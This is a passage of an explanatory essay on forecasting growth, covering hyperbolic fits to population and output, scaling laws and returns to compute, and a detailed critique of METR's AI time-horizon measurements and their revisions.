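Population and economic output have natural units. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population spanning about two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not expect the curve to continue. He suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat", according to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026). *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) shows that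 the curve still matched the real population until the 1990s.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer provided a mechanism for faster-than-exponential population growth, in which more people have more ideas, better technology feeds a larger population, and that population has still more ideas. Using population estimates going back a million years, he found that the annual growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people, at about half a percentage point per billion. Extrapolating this relationship from three billion people in 1960 also gives an infinite population in the 2020s.

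A slightly more general formula covers most of this debate. If y is population or output,

growth rate = s·y^B.

When B is zero, growth is exponential. When B is positive, the solution is

y = (s·B·(t₀ − t))^(−1/B),

which reaches infinity at t₀. Kremer's proportional growth is the case B = 1, the standard hyperbolic curve. A smaller positive B only makes the approach to infinity start from slower acceleration.

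Several researchers have fitted curves to world output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to the years 1 to 1973 with an R-squared of 0.996, although its preferred model is a steeper hyperbola. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) also fits a hyperbola and reports that output shifted from about 1950 to a slower path, which is now exponential. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) went back to 10,000 BCE. He put world output in that year at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or four million people living on $400 a year each.

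| Fit | Quantity | B | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster | Population | About 1 | 2026, give or take 5.5 years |
| *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* | Output | 1 | 1987 |
| *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* | Output | 1 | 1979 |
| Roodman | Output | About 0.55 | 2047, give or take 16 years |

The first three dates have passed. The hyperbola with an R-squared of 0.996 fitted nearly two thousand years of data and was due to reach infinity 14 years after the data ended.

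Roodman added random shocks to the growth formula, so that a plague or a burst of invention could affect everything that followed. He hoped this would make an infinite future only one possibility among many, but starting from 2019, the fitted model gave only a 1 in 10^69 chance that output would never explode. Both this figure and the 16-year margin rest on the assumption that the equation has the right form. Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion.

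Roodman also ran hindcasts to see where each new data point fell in the model's predicted range. If the model were right, the points would be spread evenly across that range. Those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. The model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and has overestimated it recently. Its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, but output had doubled over the 19 years to 2019, an average of 3.7% a year. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model also gives a 50% chance of 30% yearly growth by 2043.

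### One curve or several exponentials

A sequence of separate exponentials better accounts for the misses around the Industrial Revolution. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one in 2000, using estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming, and would double about every 6 years once industry had fully taken over. Each period ended after output had grown a few hundredfold. If the next jump in speed were as large as the last two, output would double every week or two. Hanson thought this might happen within a century but called the evidence weak, which is fair because the pattern is based on only two jumps. Recent growth has also been much slower than a doubling every six years.

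According to AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, Hanson's view implies that growth should stay slower than a continuous curve predicts for as long as the current period lasts, then perhaps jump. Choosing between the two views depends on past data, most of which are poor. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

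A modest error in one population estimate can reverse the trend in growth rates. Widely used figures put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. These figures imply that growth sped up from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%. Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

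One commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepts that the early data are very noisy but still prefers continuous acceleration, because three exponentials need more constants than one accelerating curve and fit the better data since 1500 badly. Another commenter gives more weight to evidence about how similar systems grow than to the number of constants. This seems reasonable, since the early data can't settle the question and a penalty for extra constants is only a substitute for knowledge of the mechanism.

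In rich countries, the link from output to population in Kremer's loop has also broken, because higher incomes no longer lead to larger families. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this to reconcile the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years with the steady growth rate of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, more output could again add workers and researchers, this time AI systems, and the loop might restart. Bronze Age population estimates cannot show whether AI systems can replace people in this way.

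### Repeated S-curves in the history of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the idea of successive growth periods to AI itself, using S-curves instead of exponentials. Their main series is the cumulative number of famous AI systems, with 60 readings between 1950 and 2023. They fitted a sum of three logistic waves:

y = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

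Here aᵢ is the number of systems that wave i eventually adds, mᵢ is its midpoint and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. The waves add 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. Jin and colleagues conclude that the current wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough, and that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

| Curve | AIC (lower is better) | R-squared |
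|---|---|---|
| Three logistic waves | 168.6 | 0.9996 |
| Log-periodic power law | 168.9 | 0.9995 |
| One logistic | 371.1 | 0.985 |
| Exponential | 443.7 | 0.945 |

Judging from the published scores, the three-wave curve had nine fitted constants and the exponential had only one. The three-wave curve leads by 275 points after the AIC's 16-point penalty for the eight extra constants. Under the BIC, the penalty would be about 33 points and the lead 258. The three-wave curve therefore fits better than this exponential by either criterion, even allowing for its extra constants. But an ordinary exponential has two constants. With only one, this exponential could not adjust its level and growth rate separately, which put it at a disadvantage.

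Both scores also rely on the 60 errors being independent, which is doubtful for a running total because each reading includes all the earlier ones. If neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.8, the 60 readings would provide about as much information as seven independent ones, which is fewer than the number of constants fitted to them.

The curve in second place, a log-periodic power law, trails the three waves by only 0.3 AIC points, which is a practical tie. It adds oscillations to growth that heads for a breakdown, or singularity, at a finite date. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* explored a related idea and found faster-than-exponential growth in population, output and stock indices. The fits therefore give grounds to reject a very simple exponential, but not to favour levelling off over a singularity.

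The forecast of a slowdown depends on the third wave. Its midpoint falls just after the data end, which is where logistic fits made early in a wave tend to put it. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two. The third waves in these fits all have midpoints before 2023, and their ceilings add up to about 1,190, well below the 1,665 in the combined fit. The paper reports no hindcast that might show which estimate to trust.

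Repeated S-curves are also consistent with acceleration. The second wave was 4 times the size of the first and the third was 26 times the size of the second, while successive midpoints were 36 and 31 years apart. The forecast levels off because the formula includes only three waves, and the fit contains no information about when a fourth might begin or how large it might be.

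## Progress measured against computing power and research effort

Some forecasters measure progress against its inputs rather than against dates. For AI, the easiest input to measure is compute, the amount of calculation that developers use to train or run a system. Many people argue that AI capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and that progress looks steady only because compute has grown exponentially. In *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, Lagerkvist makes the first half of this argument about language models, which need far more training text for a modest improvement. Lagerkvist adds that if improvement were exponential, a single new text would make a noticeable difference, which is absurd. However, this point concerns growth with each added text rather than growth over time.

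### From a logarithm to a straight line

Suppose that

score = a + b·log₂(compute).

When returns are logarithmic, exponential growth in the input produces linear progress over time. The table holds b, the gain from each doubling of compute, at 3 and varies only how fast compute grows.

| How compute grows | Points gained, years 1–5 | Points gained, years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 9 months | 20 | 20 |
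| Doubles every 18 months | 10 | 10 |
| Adds its starting amount again every year | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Starts with a 9-month doubling time, and each point gained raises its growth rate by 5% of the starting rate | 34 | 93 |

The third row is a logarithmic curve in time. In the fourth, progress feeds back into compute, perhaps because better AI attracts more investment, and the score follows 20·(e^(0.2t) − 1), an exponential with an added constant. This requires compute to grow almost seven-trillion-fold in ten years, compared with about 10,000-fold in the first row. If returns are logarithmic, the supply of chips will soon limit a feedback loop that works only by buying more of them.

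### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power in five fields.

| Field and measure | Change per tenfold increase | Change per doubling | Data points | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating | +242 | +73 | 31 | 0.88 |
| Go, Elo rating | +246 | +74 | 104 | 0.49 |
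| Three-day weather forecast, temperature error | −0.33°F | −0.10°F | 22 | 0.94 |
| Protein folding, match to the real structure (0 to 100) | +6.7 | +2.0 | 5 | 0.87 |
| BP's offshore exploration, share of successful wells | +43 points | +13 points | 33 | 0.85 |

The way chess programs search suggests why returns to computing power might be logarithmic. If each player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Search depth therefore grows with the logarithm of computing power, and so will the rating if each extra move of depth adds about the same number of points.

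The regressions are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because performance and computing power both rose steadily over the decades, and the fitted slope would be much the same whatever caused the gains. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year while their computing power grew by 0.14 powers of ten a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 269 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, close to the fitted 242. For three-day weather forecasts, the same division gives 0.35°F per tenfold increase, compared with a fitted 0.33°F. Moore's and Wright's laws are hard to tell apart for the same reason.

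Because a correlation between two trends proves little, Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineers' experiments. American weather forecasters, for example, test whether a model improves when it runs for longer than a real forecast would allow. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. This is good evidence that computing power matters. The team's estimate is a little below the regression's 242, which makes sense if the regression's figure also includes some of the gains from better programs.

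Those gains were large, even though Thompson and colleagues attribute only 12% of the variation in chess ratings to factors other than computing power. They cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC. To reach that level, Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that evaluated 200 million positions a second.

The data on proteins and oil are thin. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded computing figures for only five systems. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were sparse or implausible. At BP, the success rate for a given amount of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out, while growth in computing added only about ten points a year. The protein and oil measures both have a maximum of 100, so neither can follow a straight line for long.

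The data aren't enough to establish a logarithmic relationship either. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, and R-squared fell to 0.80 for chess but rose to 0.63 for Go. These values aren't strictly comparable with those for the logarithmic fits, because one version uses logged performance. The power-law exponents are small, between 0.02 and 0.11. With the chess exponent of 0.05, a power law differs from a logarithm by at most 11% of the total rise, even over a hundred-million-fold range of computing power.

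The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so a power law in Elo points has no clear meaning. Because Elo is logarithmic, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) treats the chess result as a power law in playing strength. A gain of 242 points multiplies strength by four, and chess programs grew about 24% stronger each year.

### Language models and the power law in loss

Research on language models began with a power law too. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that it falls smoothly as training compute increases, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the estimates. The usual form is

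loss = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is compute and E is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. With Hoffmann's figures, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that it takes about 90 times as much compute to halve the part of the loss above the floor. That puts α at about 0.15, so a tenfold increase removes roughly 30% of the excess.

Developers followed the first version, in which Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the original fits. Following the wrong rule did negligible harm at the scales Kaplan tested, but the harm grew at larger scales.

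Few users care about loss, and converting it into a measure they do care about changes the curve. Suppose a task fails if any step goes wrong, and the error rate per step halves with each 90-fold increase in compute.

| Compute | Error per step | −log₁₀ of the error | Success on a 50-step task | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1.4 | 13% | 17 steps |
| 90 | 2% | 1.7 | 36% | 34 steps |
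| 8,100 | 1% | 2.0 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 729,000 | 0.5% | 2.3 | 78% | 138 steps |

If compute grows exponentially, the rows are equally spaced in time. The values in the third column then rise linearly, success on the 50-step task follows an S-curve, and the task length grows exponentially.

How progress is measured affects claims that AI is hitting a wall. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and finds that at the top end a tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. But the fitted curve levels off near 95%, so the gains in points had to shrink. The same fit implies that each tenfold increase cuts the remaining gap to that ceiling by a factor of about 3.6, so progress is steady when the gap is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

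The choice of measure also determines whether a poorer developer can catch up. If one company's compute grows fivefold a year and another's grows 2.5-fold, the gap between their scores widens by b points every year when the score is logarithmic in compute. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any score with a ceiling.

### Compute and algorithms rise together

Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Suppose they add q points a year, and let g be the yearly growth rate of compute:

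score = a + k·ln(C) + q·t, with ln(C) = ln(C₀) + g·t.

A regression of the score on ln(C) alone gives a slope of k + q/g, which credits compute with everything the algorithms did.

Comparing models of different sizes trained the same way can separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared four models from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Their capability score uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index but a different scale. They estimated k, the effect of compute, at 0.168 on average and the contribution of algorithms at about 0.3 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a regression that ignored algorithms would give a slope of about 0.35, twice the estimated effect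 of compute.

The estimate of k is uncertain, however, because it ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three generations. GPT-5 is 1.05 points above GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale. With the same training recipe, that gain would take about 190 times as much compute if k is 0.20, but 6,300 times as much if k is 0.12. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

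The formula also assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models of two designs. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM networks to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since the LSTM. Two changes whose value grows with scale, the transformer and Hoffmann's rule for dividing up compute, made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

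If that is right, much of what looks like a yearly improvement in algorithms comes from growing compute and would fade if compute stopped growing. But this is a long extrapolation, because the study's largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model.

### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into a forecast. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Both the horizon and compute had grown exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Within the model, this makes the horizon a power law in compute, so

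growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They checked the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, mostly by inferring horizons from benchmark scores. Fitting a single slope to all 30 data points gave an R-squared of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. With fixed algorithms, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8, so doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times as much compute. That is far less than the factor of 90 in the error-rate table.

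The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests, because that milestone was further away and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

The largest models fell slightly below the straight line, which hints that returns diminish faster than a power law predicts. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. This modest bend affects the forecast more than the slowdown in spending does, although it is barely detectable in 30 data points.

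Strict proportionality between compute and time horizons fits more recent data poorly. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, but horizon growth has since sped up to roughly tenfold a year. Under the model, compute growth should have sped up to match, yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Something else must have contributed, and the obvious candidate is the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The model also leaves out AI systems doing research themselves. Whitfill and colleagues say the model stops applying if software can improve itself without more compute.

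### Researchers as an input

People are an input as well, and the computer chip has the best-known record of how much they achieve. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as a product:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) reports that doubling chip density at the pace of Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept growing exponentially because the industry kept hiring more of them. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the study, puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8% a year.

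If hiring had stopped, the number of doublings would have grown logarithmically over time, assuming that each doubling makes the next one harder by the same percentage. A fixed research staff that started at a rate of one doubling every two years would have achieved about six doublings in 20 years instead of ten.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings a chip is about 33 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds 33 million times as many transistors as the first one did. An eighteenfold increase in researchers seems small by comparison. Measured in transistors per researcher, productivity has soared. Bloom and colleagues have a good reason to measure it in doublings per researcher instead, since economists measure growth in percentages, but the fall in productivity depends on that choice.

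AI systems could become researchers too. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a scenario model of AI development, compute affects the speed of progress rather than its level:

speed of progress = research productivity × √(research compute).

In the model, compute doubles every six months, and productivity rises tenfold as AI moves from the bottom of the capability scale to the top. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Growing compute would speed up progress even if productivity stayed constant. In that case, if crossing the whole scale still took 18 months, the halfway point would come after about 11. The tenfold rise is an assumption, so the model illustrates what feedback would do but isn't evidence that it is happening.

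### How fast compute is growing

Forecasts from the logarithmic formula depend on which compute the forecaster has in mind. Epoch AI's estimates of growth vary widely.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 7.6 months |
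| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

The nine-month figure comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. In 2023 the same measure grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The spending figures are from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026.

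Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while, because developers can devote a larger share of the world's chips to one model or train it for longer, but neither the share nor the training time can keep increasing indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. Without longer runs, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. If training compute eventually grew no faster than chip sales do now, the part of progress that comes from compute would slow by 43%.

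Money is another constraint. The cost of training a leading model has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would be about 500 times higher in five years. If budgets stopped growing and developers relied on falling chip prices alone, the part of a logarithmic score driven by computing power would still rise linearly, but at about a quarter of its recent rate.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) relates the scaling law to time by calculating how much useful compute a developer can accumulate by a given year. With fixed hardware, the total depends on efficiency. If efficiency stays constant, ten years yields ten times as much compute as one year, so a score that rises with the logarithm of compute improves more and more slowly. If efficiency doubles every two years, the ten-year total is about 89 times one year's compute at the starting efficiency.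 If it doubles every 16 months, as researchers once estimated for image-recognition algorithms, the total is about 350 times that amount.

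## The task-length trend for AI systems

A forecast based on compute still needs a measure of what the resulting AI systems can do, and most recent fits use METR's time horizon. The horizon is expressed in minutes of human work, a unit with a true zero, but it is estimated rather than measured directly. METR fits one curve to a model's successes and failures on a couple of hundred tasks to estimate its horizon, then fits a second curve through the horizons of successive models, and both steps can introduce errors.

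### Timing people, then testing models

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 were software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning, and 66 were single steps lasting 1 to 30 seconds. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

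To get the human times, the team timed skilled engineers and researchers, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. The team collected over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On the tasks longer than a few seconds, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes after one hour and four hours give a time of two hours. For 21 tasks, the team had to estimate the time.

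These people knew little about the projects beforehand, much like a new employee or a freelancer. On some real fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI performance on those fixes matched what the contractors' times would predict. Measured against the maintainers' times, the horizon would have been two to four doublings shorter.

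Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic regression:

chance of success = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

In this formula, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The formula resembles item response theory, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty, except that difficulty comes from timing people instead of from the models' answers. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed results most likely. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, which makes a family of 16 variants count as much as four unrelated tasks.

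Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80%, this is h·(1/4)^(1/β).

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Putting both figures into the formula gives β = ln(4)/ln(719/70), or about 0.6, and the fitted curve then makes these predictions:

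| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The curve falls slowly, and METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to show where Opus 4.6 starts to fail at nearly everything. The horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, therefore depends partly on results from much shorter tasks. When METR refit the curve as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though that record is better than the real one.

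This happens because, under a steep curve, failure on a one-minute task is almost impossible, so even a few such failures make a steep curve fit the results very poorly. The fitted curve is therefore shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the short failures allows a steeper curve, which nearly doubles the 80% horizon but lowers the 50% horizon. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes a similar oddity, in which doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

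A 50% success rate at a given task length mostly reflects a mix of tasks that a model reliably solves and tasks that it reliably fails. According to METR, GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running a model more often on the same tasks therefore adds little information, so better estimates need more tasks.

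### From horizons to a doubling time

The second stage fits an ordinary least-squares line to ln(h) against release date. METR first published the trend in March 2025. A later version of Kwa and colleagues' paper covers 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in April 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. o3 was already well above the fitted line, but 12 models over six years gave little evidence about whether the growth rate was changing.

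In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives doubling times from both sets of tasks, with 95% ranges where METR calculated them, and the figure from the November 2026 update.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 170 (Kwa and colleagues) | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166 to 240) |
| 170 (METR, with later models) | From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) |
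| 170 (METR, with later models) | From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| 228 | From 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 170 (METR, with later models) | From 2024 | 109 days |
| 228 | From 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | 3.6 months, or about 110 days |

For models released since 2023, the revision shortened the estimated doubling time by 21%, making estimated growth 26% faster. At the early end of the series, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while at the late end, GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but comparisons showed only a small effect. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

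*METR Time Horizons* described recent growth as tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

METR fits the logistic formula to each model separately and, as Fithian points out, release dates play no part in those fits. The formula therefore can't be responsible for the exponential trend. If each new model could handle tasks half an hour longer than the last, the same method would produce a linear trend in task length. *How to game the METR plot* argues instead that the exponential follows almost automatically from the formula, because a new model that solves one more task will continue the trend.

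A comment on *How to game the METR plot* makes a better objection, which attributes more of the exponential trend to the logarithmic scale for task length. The 228 tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings, so there are about 14 tasks per doubling. If the tasks were evenly spread across the doublings, a model that solved 14 more than its predecessor would have roughly twice the horizon, whether the predecessor's horizon was one minute or one hour. Exponential growth in minutes is then much the same finding as a steady rise in the number of tasks solved. That rise is still a finding, because the number could have risen unsteadily or levelled off.

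### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, the best models were solving most of the longest tasks. METR's January revision had increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for recent models more precise. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later, METR added Opus 4.6.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the upper end was again more than five times the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If a model can do nearly every task in the suite, the results can put a lower limit on its horizon but hardly an upper one. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8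 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Longer tasks are expensive to make and even more expensive to time. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the other times. Across all 228 tasks, experts set the times for 29%. The trend may also look different on longer tasks. Fithian notes that difficulty for AI systems could rise unusually fast or hardly at all as the time people need increases beyond the current range.

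What counts as one task is also less clear when the work lasts for weeks. METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Cotra argues that many software projects lasting several months are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to finish projects of any length, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. Cotra thinks splitting up projects this way probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

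The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Comparing this directly with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is risky because the tasks changed, and even the smaller revision in January moved some horizons by more than half.

The update also included open-ended work, where models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

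Models can do poorly on such work and still be improving at it quickly. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on the cleaner ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. However, all of those tasks had automatic scoring. There is no comparable series of results yet for the tests of judgment, so it isn't known whether the 3.6-month doubling time applies to that kind of work.

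### How much the levels can move

In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its method, METR examined how much its horizons depended on modelling choices. The fitting software had included regularization, a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length for a strong model, which passes most tasks, and at a shorter one for a weak model, which fails most of them. The error had therefore slightly exaggerated growth. Correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

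Other changes made a larger difference to Opus 4.6, which was nearest the limit of the suite:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same steepness β for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

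The version with the same steepness for every model is arguably the best curve METR tried, because it predicted results better than the others when METR cross-validated them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time. Estimating a separate steepness for each model seems to add more noise than information.

Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of the five machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on several of these. A developer could have trained on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized these five. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. For most other models, removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%.

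The human times are another large source of uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual successful attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true time, and 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors don't simply average out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have times that are too high, and solving them makes a strong model look better than it is. However, treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%, so greatly inflated times for the longest tasks can't explain most of the result.

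To correct for the noise more fully, METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how much this raised the horizon, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The extrapolation is uncertain because adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon for Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

Some corrections raise the estimated horizons. Averaging only the successful human attempts leaves out people who gave up or failed, many of whom would have needed longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the horizons' error ranges by 14%.

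### Which errors change the slope

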